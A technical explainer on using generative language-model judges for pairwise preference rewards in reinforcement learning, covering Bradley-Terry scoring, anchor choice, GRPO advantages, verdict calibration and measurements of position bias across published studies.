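# Position bias and reference anchors in pairwise preference scoring by generative judges

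## Pairwise judges as a source of reward

Pairwise preference scoring trains a language model on comparisons. A second language model, the judge, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The training software converts that choice into a number, the reward, and makes the model more likely to produce high-reward responses and less likely to produce low-reward ones. Developers use this method for tasks whose answers a program can't check, such as writing a short story, giving advice on a career change, or proposing a research project.

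The reward should reflect how good a response is, but it also depends on the other response in the comparison and on which of the two comes first in the judge's prompt.

### Tasks without an answer key

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and each response it samples during training is called a *rollout*.

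For some tasks the reward is easy to compute. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the stored solution and return 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, or it can run code against a set of tests. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a spectrum from such problems, through questions whose answers have a looser form, to creative writing and long conversations, where no reference answer exists and quality depends on what people prefer. Open research is also at that end. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citation counts to determine which of two published papers had more impact, but an idea the policy has just produced has no citations, and nobody has an objective, universal criterion for grading it.

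People can't grade responses fast enough to keep up with training, which may run through thousands or even millions of batches of fresh responses, so a model grades them instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, a scoring model learns from comparisons that people supply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that replace human graders as proxy objectives. The policy learns to produce what the model rewards, which matches what the developers wanted only to the extent that the model judges well.

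### One score or a comparison

A reward model can score responses one at a time, taking the prompt and a single response as input. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, call this design discriminative. The reward model that Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) built for research ideas in *IdeaReward* works this way. It scores each idea alone, and sorting the scores gives a ranking. Ten responses need only ten scores, and any two can then be compared without running the model again.

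Scores are harder to interpret. *UniCreative* (2026) points out that an "8/10" for a poem is ambiguous without a fixed point of reference. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, note that scores often lack calibration across prompts, so the same number can stand for different quality on different tasks. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem. A reader who cannot say whether a story deserves a 7 or an 8 can often say which of two stories is better, and Tong and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing research ideas in pairs. However, a comparison does not show how good either story is, since one can be better than the other whether both are good or both are dreadful.

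A *generative judge* is a language model that compares responses by generating text or a verdict token, such as the letter A or B. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write.) When its verdicts are used in training, it is also called a generative reward model. Pan and colleagues distinguish systems that use the probability the model assigns to a particular token from systems that have it write a critique. "Generative" and "pairwise" are separate properties, since a generative model can also grade a single response. Some judges combine pairwise comparison with individual scores. The judge in *Writing-Zero*, for example, reads a pair, writes a critique, and then gives each response a score between 0 and 10.

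### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard link between scores and comparisons is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score s, and that the chance of one item beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(x beats y) = sigmoid(s_x − s_y), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response x has a score of 2 and response y a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so x should win about 73% of comparisons with y. If the scores were equal, x should win 50%, and if y were ahead by 1, x should win about 27%.

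Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 0.73 as scores of 2 and 1, because the formula uses only the difference. The *log-odds* of a probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), undo the sigmoid, so 0.73 gives a gap of about 1 between the two responses' scores. Repeated comparisons of x with y can recover only this gap, not the score of either response.

Most single-response reward models also learn using this formula. Developers collect pairs in which people preferred one response, have the model score both, and minimise −log sigmoid(s_chosen − s_rejected). If the model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. Training raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The model therefore learns from pairs but sees only one response at a time in use. Xu and colleagues consider this mismatch a main weakness of the usual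 approach, and therefore argue for keeping the comparison throughout training.

A generative judge's preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. The judge may prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, a cycle that no assignment of scores can produce. The model also has no term for presentation order, so the probability that x beats y and the probability that y beats x sum to 1 regardless of which response appears first. A judge's probabilities need not sum to 1 in this way, and where they don't, the model at best approximates the judge's behavior.

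### Choosing an opponent

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each rollout, but a pairwise judge compares two responses, so using its verdicts as rewards requires choosing what to compare each rollout with.

One solution is to compare every rollout with a single response, called the *anchor*. The anchor can come from outside the policy, as when Xu and colleagues use a ground-truth answer that accompanies the prompt. Jia and colleagues instead draw one of the rollouts at random to serve as a temporary reference for the rest. The anchor can also be the policy's own greedy output, which Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, describe as part of the typical procedure.

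A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. To produce a rollout, the software draws each token at random according to those probabilities, which is why four rollouts for one prompt are four different texts. In *greedy decoding* (temperature 0), the software takes the most probable token at every step instead, so the same policy given the same prompt should return the same text each time. That text isn't necessarily the most probable response as a whole, since a likely first word can lead into a stretch where every continuation is unlikely. But it is easy to produce and doesn't need a human author.

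Tong and colleagues use a round-robin tournament instead of a single anchor. Each rollout is compared with every other, and its reward is its share of wins. Four rollouts require six comparisons, against four with a single anchor, and sixteen require 120, against 16. Generative judges are large models and may write at length before each verdict, so needing fewer comparisons is a practical argument for the anchor.

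### One training step

For example, given the prompt "Write a short note to a colleague whose father has died," the policy samples a group of four rollouts, each a different note. It also produces a fifth note by greedy decoding to use as the anchor.

The software now builds a judge prompt for each rollout. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints an example template from MT-Bench, an evaluation for chat models. The template tells the model to act as an impartial judge, weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The user's question comes next, followed by the answer of "Assistant A" and then the answer of "Assistant B". The positions of these two answers are the *slots*, with slot A first. The template also tells the judge not to let the order influence its decision, which suggests that judges can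 be sensitive to order.

Suppose the developer puts the rollout in slot A and the anchor in slot B. In Wang and colleagues' version, the reward is the probability that the judge assigns to the letter A as its verdict. This is the *preference probability*, the probability that the judge prefers the rollout to the anchor. Suppose also that the four notes receive rewards of 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.25.

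What happens next depends on the training algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization train an additional model to predict how much reward to expect, and then ask whether a response did better or worse than predicted. GRPO dispenses with that model and takes the average of the group as its expectation. For rollout i in a group with rewards r_1 to r_G, the *advantage* is

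advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The four rewards have a mean of 0.60. Their squared distances from it average 0.0525, and the square root of that, 0.229, is the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | +0.25 | +1.09 |
| 2 | 0.75 | +0.15 | +0.65 |
| 3 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.22 |
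| 4 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −1.53 |

(Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation. That shrinks all four advantages by the same factor and changes no sign.)

The judge scored the third note slightly above the anchor, but the note's advantage is negative because the rest of the group scored higher still. Beating the anchor does not by itself give a rollout a positive advantage, because the advantage depends on how its score against the anchor compares with those of the other rollouts.

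The update then changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so notes 1 and 2 become more probable and notes 3 and 4 less so. Every token in a note gets the same advantage, including those in the clumsy phrases of a good note. To limit the size of the step, GRPO stops encouraging further change in a rollout's probability once it has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, and adds a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the policy from before this training began. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the changed policy. Greedy decoding from the changed policy can give a different note for the same prompt, so an anchor generated this way can change during training.

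The formula for the advantage implies that if all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This weakens the complaint about calibration across prompts, at least where GRPO is the algorithm. A scoring model that tends to score poems higher than legal advice does no harm through that alone, since each poem is compared only with other poems written for the same prompt.

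Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of magnifying small differences in reward, including accidental ones, when the judge barely distinguishes the rollouts. Two rewards of 0.51 and two of 0.49 produce advantages of +1 and −1, just as two of 0.9 and two of 0.1 would. One variant of GRPO therefore omits the division and uses the reward minus the mean, as shown in the third column of the table. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that rewards also vary little when only a few rollouts succeed at a hard task. Omitting the division gives these prompts less weight, although a policy could learn a good deal from them.

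The developer chose both the anchor and the order in this step, since neither the prompt nor the rollouts determined them. If a gifted letter-writer had written the anchor, the judge would presumably have given all four notes a lower reward. If the rollouts had gone into slot B, a judge with a *position bias*, a tendency to favour one slot regardless of its content, would have returned different probabilities for the same four notes. Subtracting the mean cancels the effect of either choice only if it moves all four rewards by an equal amount. A change of anchor that shifts every score gap equally still moves a reward of 0.55 further than one of 0.85, because a sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat near 0 and 1.

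## How a judge's verdict becomes a number

The rewards of 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.25 for the four condolence notes were the probabilities that the judge assigned to a single-letter verdict. The developer could instead have sampled one verdict and recorded only the winner, asked the judge the same question ten times and counted the votes, or had it grade the size of the difference. These methods can give different rewards for the same note, even with the same judge, anchor and order.

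### Ways to read a verdict

A language model's next-token probabilities come from numbers called logits, one for each token. At the point where the verdict belongs, the software can keep the logits of "A" and "B", here a and b, and ignore the rest. The preference probability of the response in slot A is then

p = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = sigmoid(a − b)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a − b in place of the score gap, but a − b does not necessarily measure a difference in quality.

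The other methods need only the judge's text, so they also work with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities.

| Method | Cost per comparison | Possible values | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token probability | One pass over the prompt, plus any reasoning | Any number between 0 and 1 | None, but close calls should land near 0.5 |
| One sampled verdict | One call | 0 or 1 | Only if the prompt allows them; usually worth 0.5 |
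| Share of N votes | N calls | N + 1 | An even split |
| Graded verdict | One call | One per grade | Only if the scale has a middle grade |
| Two scores | One call, or two if scored separately | Differences between scores | Frequent if the judge reuses a few scores |

Sampling a single verdict takes little compute but gives a coarse reward. If three of four rollouts beat the anchor, all three get a reward of 1, even if one is much better than the others. Sampling several verdicts and using the share of votes as the reward is finer but takes much more compute. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) took the majority of 16 judgments from a judge that explained its verdicts. Voting raised the judge's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on one test set and from 78.3% to 79.3% on another, and required about 16 times as much generated text. These figures don't show how useful the share of votes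 is as a reward, because accuracy depends only on which response wins.

Hong and colleagues also trained judges to give a grade from −3 to 3, with no zero and therefore no ties. For judges that only name a winner, they divided the reward of +1 or −1 by the length of the reasoning, assuming that long deliberation indicates a close call. They then trained a policy with each kind of judge and tested both policies on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with GPT-4 as judge. The length-corrected win rates were 31.9% with grades and 31.6% with winners only. The judge that gave grades was trained on 4,000 examples and the other on 6,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scale.

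Scoring two responses separately can hide differences that the judge is able to detect, because judges tend to use few of the available values. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses one at a time from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same pairs directly, it declared a tie in 3.9%. The direct comparison was right on 78.5% of the pairs whose scores tied but whose reference labels did not.

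### Why reasoning pushes the probability to 0 or 1

Many judges write an analysis before the verdict. Suppose the analysis ends, "The second note is warmer and more specific, so B is better." The model predicts the verdict token from all the preceding text, including this sentence, so B gets a probability near 1 even if the decision was close. That probability doesn't reflect how likely the judge was to write a different analysis that favored A.

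If o stands for the text of the reasoning, the judge's overall probability of choosing A is

P(A) = Σ_o P(o) × P(A | o)

where the sum runs over every analysis the judge might write. Reading the token after one analysis gives only P(A | o) for that analysis.

Suppose the judge produces ten analyses of responses A and B. The token probability for A is 0.99 after each of the seven that favour A and 0.01 after each of the three that favour B. The average is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, almost exactly A's share of the votes. The log-odds of 0.696 are 0.83 and those of 0.99 are 4.6, so the probability from a single analysis that favours A overstates the gap between the responses more than fivefold.

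If the judge samples its reasoning at random, single readings are right on average but noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the mean of ten. If the judge writes its reasoning by greedy decoding, it produces the same analysis each time, so repeating the question never reveals the other 30%. *RRC*, by Wang and colleagues, describes this collapse as a reason to build rewards from rankings instead of token probabilities.

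*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the collapse as the average standard deviation of the judge's verdict distribution. On RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, GPT-4o's spread fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 with it. The spread of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 0.318 to 0.215. When a judge picks one of two options with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). If every pair had the same spread, GPT-4o's 0.065 would correspond to a probability of about 0.996, and Llama's 0.215 to about 0.95. GPT-4o's verdicts were therefore close to certain even without reasoning, while Llama's still varied somewhat with it.

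### Using the whole distribution

In the same study, Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether the discarded probabilities help to identify the better response, using GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as judges. They used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which all human raters agreed. The judges scored each response from 1 to 9 in a separate prompt, scored both in one prompt, or named the better one, with or without a short explanation first.

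The study then compared the judge's most likely score with the probability-weighted mean. If a judge gives a note a 7 with probability 0.5, an 8 with 0.3 and a 9 with 0.2, the most likely score is 7 and the mean is 7.7. If a second note gets a 7 with probability 1, the two notes tie on most likely score, but the first has the higher mean. A correct winner earned one point and a tie earned half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format, reasoning and test set. The table shows some of the results, as percentages on RewardBench.

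| Judge and format | Most likely, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Most likely, without | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4o, naming the better | 88.4 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 90.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better | 68.9 | 74.2 | 58.9 | 68.6 |

When a judge scores each response separately, using the mean of its score distribution instead of the most likely score helps mostly by breaking ties. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs.

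When the judge names the better response, the gain comes instead from combining the probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict. With two options and one order, the mean can't change the winner, since A is the most likely verdict exactly when its probability exceeds 0.5. But the study asked every question in both orders. Taking the most likely verdict in each order produces a tie when the two disagree, while averaging the probabilities first lets the stronger preference decide. When Llama-3.1-8B could also answer "tie", combining the probabilities before picking the most likely verdict raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%, about the same as the mean's 73.2%.

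The collapse alone doesn't justify dropping reasoning. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate at naming the better response, and another small judge, Prometheus-2-7B, fell from 69.7% to 48.8%, no better than chance. GPT-4o improved on RewardBench but dropped slightly on MT-Bench, from 87.3% to 85.9%. In every test with reasoning, the judge wrote a single analysis by greedy decoding. The study therefore doesn't show how well averaging over many analyses would work, which might keep both the benefit of reasoning and the spread.

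### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, argue that the judge's training objective should average over the reasoning the judge could produce. Preference data record which response people chose, but contain no reasoning. The judge's reasoning is therefore a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that affects the outcome, so the likelihood of the recorded choice has to average over it.

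Their judge considers one response at a time. It writes an analysis, and the software then reads the probability of "Yes" as the answer to a question such as "Is this response good?" If q(y) is the average of that probability over all analyses of response y, then

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = q(y⁺) / (q(y⁺) + q(y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response people preferred. This is the Bradley-Terry model with log q as the score.

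Training should raise the logarithm of this ratio, but both its parts are averages over texts. The usual shortcut for the logarithm of an average is to raise the average of the logarithms, which is never larger and so provides a lower bound. That fails here because the denominator enters with a minus sign, which reverses the inequality. Feng and colleagues instead estimate the gradient directly from a few sampled analyses, four per response in their experiments:

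∇ log P = [q(y⁻) / (q(y⁺) + q(y⁻))] × [∇ log q(y⁺) − ∇ log q(y⁻)]

The first factor is the probability the judge currently assigns to the wrong outcome, so pairs it gets wrong have much more influence than pairs it already gets right. Feng and colleagues argue that the common alternative, a reward of 1 whenever the judge names the right winner, lacks this weighting.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, their method reached 70.4% accuracy on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% on instruction following and 85.4% on mathematics. A pairwise judge trained with GRPO to name the winner reached 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7%. That judge was a weak baseline, since it was close to guessing on the last two tests. Removing the weighting factor tests the argument better. With a smaller base model, this cut accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 81.6% to 62.1%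 on mathematics. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model without reasoning reached 69.2% and 77.2%, so the full method's advantage over it was modest.

These results are about training judges and come from tests on fixed pairs. Each judge generated its analysis by greedy decoding in those tests, so the experiments don't show whether averaging over analyses gives a better reward for training a policy.

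### Strength of preference or confidence

A preference probability of 0.95 could mean that one note is much better, that 95% of people would choose it, or that the judge is 95% sure of its verdict. The last two can be true when the first is not. If two notes are identical except for one typo, everyone may confidently prefer the clean one, even though it is only slightly better. A reward should ideally reflect the size of the difference, because GRPO turns gaps between rewards into gaps between advantages.

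A judge trained on human choices by minimising −log p(recorded choice) does best, on average, when p equals the share of people who make that choice. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that share also determines the score gap. An off-the-shelf judge has had no such training, so its token probability is better understood as confidence in its own verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether judges were less certain where people disagreed, using 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human ratings. For GPT-4o choosing between responses, the rank correlation between the judge's uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about zero.

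The probability a judge gives its verdict token is an unreliable guide to whether the verdict is right. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four open judges, which gave verdicts without reasoning, on 2,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three benchmarks, excluding ties. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping verdicts by confidence, ranged from 0.09 to 0.24. The smallest judge was at least 90% confident on 91% of the MT-Bench pairs, and a quarter of those verdicts disagreed with the human labels. Averaging the probabilities over both orders of the responses reduced the calibration error for every judge and benchmark, but didn't remove it. Landesberg found similar overconfidence on 490 pairs. Where the token probability of A averaged 0.98, A was better only 61% of the time.

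In Landesberg's study, asking the judge to state a probability reduced calibration error from 0.27 to 0.12. Stated confidence also had a lower calibration error for three of the four judges that Badshah and colleagues tested, but it couldn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Correct verdicts had higher stated confidence than incorrect ones about half the time, which is chance level, compared with 66% to 80% of the time for token probabilities. A judge that reports 80% for every pair and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but using that number as a reward would give every rollout the same score.

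Voting avoids the collapse, but doesn't guarantee calibration either. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) drew ten reasoned verdicts per pair from each of six judges and used the share of votes as confidence. On human preference data, the calibration error ranged from 0.07 to 0.31. A linear probe, a small model trained to predict from the judge's internal state whether its verdict is correct, had errors of 0.04 to 0.09 and used about a tenth of the compute. On the easier RewardBench, however, the probe did worse than voting for most judges. Votes can agree and still be wrong, because repeated sampling averages out only what varies between samples. If the judge favours slot A and the rollout is in slot A every time, all ten votes share that bias.

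## How much presentation order changes verdicts

A judge that responds only to quality should pick the same response whichever is shown first, so swapping the two responses can reveal a bias that repeated votes share.

Judges often change their verdict when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. In 2023, the paper introducing MT-Bench (Lianmin Zheng et al.) and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang et al.) reported that judges favoured one position, most often the first. More recent measurements show that the favoured position depends on the judge and the prompt, and that a judge's verdicts can change with the order even when it favours neither position overall.

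### Four measures

Suppose two judges each compare ten pairs in both orders, and one response in each pair is better.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins in both orders | 5 pairs | 5 pairs |
| Worse response wins in both orders | 1 pair | 1 pair |
| Slot A wins in both orders | 4 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Slot B wins in both orders | 0 pairs | 2 pairs |
| Flip rate | 40% | 40% |
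| Position consistency | 60% | 60% |
| Share of verdicts for slot A | 70% | 50% |
| Accuracy with the better response in slot A | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy with the better response in slot B | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy gap | 40 points | 0 points |

If the same slot wins in both orders, a different response wins each time. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs where this happens, and *position consistency* is the share where it doesn't. Let f_A be the share of pairs in which slot A wins twice and f_B the share in which slot B wins twice. Then

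flip rate = f_A + f_B

share of verdicts for slot A = 1/2 + (f_A − f_B)/2

accuracy gap = f_A − f_B

The flip rate adds the two kinds of flip, while the other two measures subtract one from the other. Judge 2 therefore flips as often as Judge 1 but has no average preference for a slot and no accuracy gap. A judge that favoured slot A for some pairs and slot B for others would show the same pattern, as would a judge that tossed a coin for every verdict, which would have a flip rate of 50%.

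The accuracy gap sets a minimum for the flip rate. If accuracy differs by 30 points between the two orders, swapping must have changed the winner in at least 30% of pairs. But flips can occur even when the gap is zero, because the gap also depends on how the benchmark arranges its pairs. If half of the better responses start in slot A, reversing every pair still leaves half of them there. A judge that always chose A would then score 50% in both orders, even though swapping changed the winner in every pair.

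### Flip rates on similar summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four language models each summarised every article, which gave six pairs per article and 1,200 in all. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner.

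In the first round, the longer summary won 74% of comparisons. The researchers therefore had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%. They then tested two prompt layouts, placing the article either before or after the two summaries.

| Judge | Article | Slot A wins twice | Slot B wins twice | Flip rate | Verdicts for slot A |
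|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | last | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | first | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | last | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | first | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | last | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | first | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% | 56.7% |
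| GPT-OSS-120b | last | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 49.5% |

Swapping the presentation order changed the winner on 24% to 53% of pairs. GPT-OSS-120b resembled Judge 2 when the article came last. It chose each slot almost equally often, but swapping the order still changed its winner on nearly a quarter of the pairs.

Moving the article changed which slot the judges favoured. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured slot A when the article came first and slot B when it came last. In seven of the eight rows, the judge favoured the slot next to the article, although GPT-OSS-120b did so by only one point when the article came last.

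Some flips would happen even if order had no effect, because a judge can give different verdicts on identical prompts. To measure this, Zarei and colleagues sent the same prompts three times for 50 of the articles, with the article last. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts between two passes, GPT-5-mini 12.8%, and GPT-OSS-120b 14.9%.

These figures make it possible to estimate the effect of order itself. Let p_A be the probability that a response wins from slot A, and p_B the probability that the same response wins from slot B. If the calls are independent, then on average

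flip rate = disagreement between repeated calls + mean of (p_A − p_B)²

For GPT-4o-mini, order accounts for about 44 of the 46 points. For GPT-OSS-120b, chance variation accounts for about 15 of the 24 points, and order for the other 9. Those 9 points correspond to a typical change of 0.3 in a response's chance of winning when the order is swapped, since 0.3² = 0.09. The split is rough because GPT-OSS-120b's flip rate on the 50 articles ranged from 20.7% to 26.0% across passes. But it suggests that order affects this judge considerably, even though neither slot benefits on average.

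Preferences that stay the same when the order is swapped almost always form coherent rankings. Each article has four summaries and therefore four possible groups of three, 800 in all. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in a group, its choices formed a cycle at most 1.7% of the time. But only 117 to 365 of the 800 groups met that condition, depending on the judge and the layout.

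Competent summaries of equal length are hard to rank, so these flip rates are probably higher than those for pairs with an obvious winner. The study had no human ratings, so it measures consistency but not accuracy.

### Accuracy in each order

When a benchmark has preference labels, researchers can compare a judge's accuracy across different presentation orders. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for five judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using each benchmark's original order, the reverse order, and a random mixture. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest of the three accuracies.

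| Judge | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 points | 46.2 points |
| RM-R1-7B, based on DeepSeek | 6.2 points | 9.9 points |
| RM-R1-7B, based on Qwen | 4.6 points | 11.9 points |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

RRM-7B's accuracy differed most between orders on PPE-IFEval, which tests how well models judge instruction following. It was 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, so swapping the responses changed the winner in at least 46% of pairs. The two accuracies average 52.7%, barely better than chance, so order influenced RRM-7B's verdicts on this benchmark far more than quality did.

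Rubric-ARM, the judge that Xu and colleagues trained, writes a list of criteria before comparing the responses. Its average difference of 1.27 points indicates little overall preference for either slot, at least where the benchmark's original order tends to put better responses in the same slot. Flips in opposite directions would cancel out in this average, as they do for Judge 2, so it doesn't measure the flip rate.

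Much larger models can also have large accuracy gaps, at least when they compare images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) includes a test on HPDv3, a dataset of image pairs labeled with human preferences.

| Judge | Original order | Reversed order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.5% | 49.9% | 34.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 88.7% | 56.1% | 32.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 61.5% | 30.2 points |

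The stronger models were more accurate in both orders, but their accuracy gaps between orders were only slightly smaller. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original order alone would have overestimated its average accuracy by 15 points. The gaps may be larger or smaller for text.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) uses "flip rate" for a different quantity, the share of repeated verdicts that disagree with the majority. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared one pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the majority.

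Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position, with A winning the majority on 21 of the 29 tasks (72%). For GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 59%, which is compatible with chance. But the paper uses "A" both for a particular response and for whichever response came first, which differ because the order was randomised in each trial. If A meant the first position, a judge that always preferred the same response would choose A about half the time, and its flip rate would be near 50%. GPT-4o-mini's median flip rate was 4%, so the verdicts probably refer to fixed responses, in which case the 72% may reflect a preference for those responses rather than for the first position.

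### Close pairs, hard tasks and prompt wording

Order should matter most when two responses are close in quality, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose the judge adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever response is in slot A. If a response would have log-odds d without this bias, it has d + b in slot A and d − b in slot B. Swapping the order changes the winner only if d is closer to zero than b is.

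With b = 1, a response with a lead of 0.5 is preferred with probability 0.82 in slot A and 0.38 in slot B, so swapping the order flips the verdict. A response with a lead of 3 is preferred with probability 0.98 in slot A and 0.88 in slot B, so it wins in either slot.

Lin Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found that position bias grows as the quality gap shrinks, while differences in length have no significant effect. Zarei and colleagues compared the similarity of the summaries in each pair. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, pairs whose verdict flipped when the order changed averaged 0.876 and pairs with consistent verdicts averaged 0.868, a negligible difference. This doesn't contradict Shi and colleagues, because two summaries can cover much the same material and still differ in quality.

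The simple model is incomplete, however, because a constant bias would make every flip favour the same slot. With the article last, GPT-4o-mini chose slot B in both orders for 36% of pairs and slot A in both orders for 10%. It changed only 1.6% of its verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, so random variation can't explain most of that 10%. The direction of the bias must therefore differ between pairs.

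Difficult tasks also make judges less consistent. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 judges on three benchmarks of general response quality and on JudgeBench, where each pair contains a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question. Consistency was lowest on JudgeBench. CompassJudger-7B was right in both orders on 49.1% of the pairs, wrong in both on 19.7%, and changed its verdict with the order on the remaining 31.1%. Prometheus-2-7B was right in both orders on 24.9%, almost exactly the 25% expected from random guessing.

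Consistency alone doesn't distinguish random guessing from a preference for a slot, although the researchers interpret inconsistency as a sign of guessing. A judge that guesses at random is consistent on half the pairs, while one that always chooses slot A is never consistent. A judge that sometimes recognises the better answer and otherwise chooses slot A could be as consistent as one that recognises it less often and otherwise guesses.

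RRM-7B's results in the tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues fit the pattern of judges being more sensitive to order on harder tasks. On the four benchmarks where its accuracy in mixed order was between 66% and 78%, order changed its accuracy by 8 to 12 points. On the two where its accuracy was 51% and 53%, order changed it by 46 and 44 points. But a judge that struggles to tell which response is better doesn't necessarily choose by position. The Qwen-based RM-R1-7B scored 55% on both of those benchmarks, and order changed its accuracy by only 5 points and 1 point.

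Verdicts also depend on the wording of the prompt. Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they allowed the judge to answer "Equal". When the judge named a winner under both prompts, the winner still differed in 10% to 24% of comparisons. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, this was several times the variation between identical calls. A flip rate measured with one prompt therefore may not hold for another.

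### Allowing the judge to answer "Equal"

An "Equal" option could reduce position bias by letting the judge decline to choose between responses of similar quality. It also creates a new inconsistency, in which the judge answers "Equal" in one order and names a winner in the other. Counting only complete reversals would miss these cases.

Zarei and colleagues found that when judges could answer "Equal", complete reversals became less common in seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, but total disagreement between the two orders increased in six of the eight. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its verdict on 27.1% of pairs without the "Equal" option and 12.8% with it. But it answered "Equal" in exactly one order on another 26.4%, which brought total disagreement to 39.2%.

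DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never answered "Equal". Even so, with the article first, adding that option raised its flip rate from 53.2% to 69.8% and the share of its verdicts for slot A from 75.6% to 84.5%.

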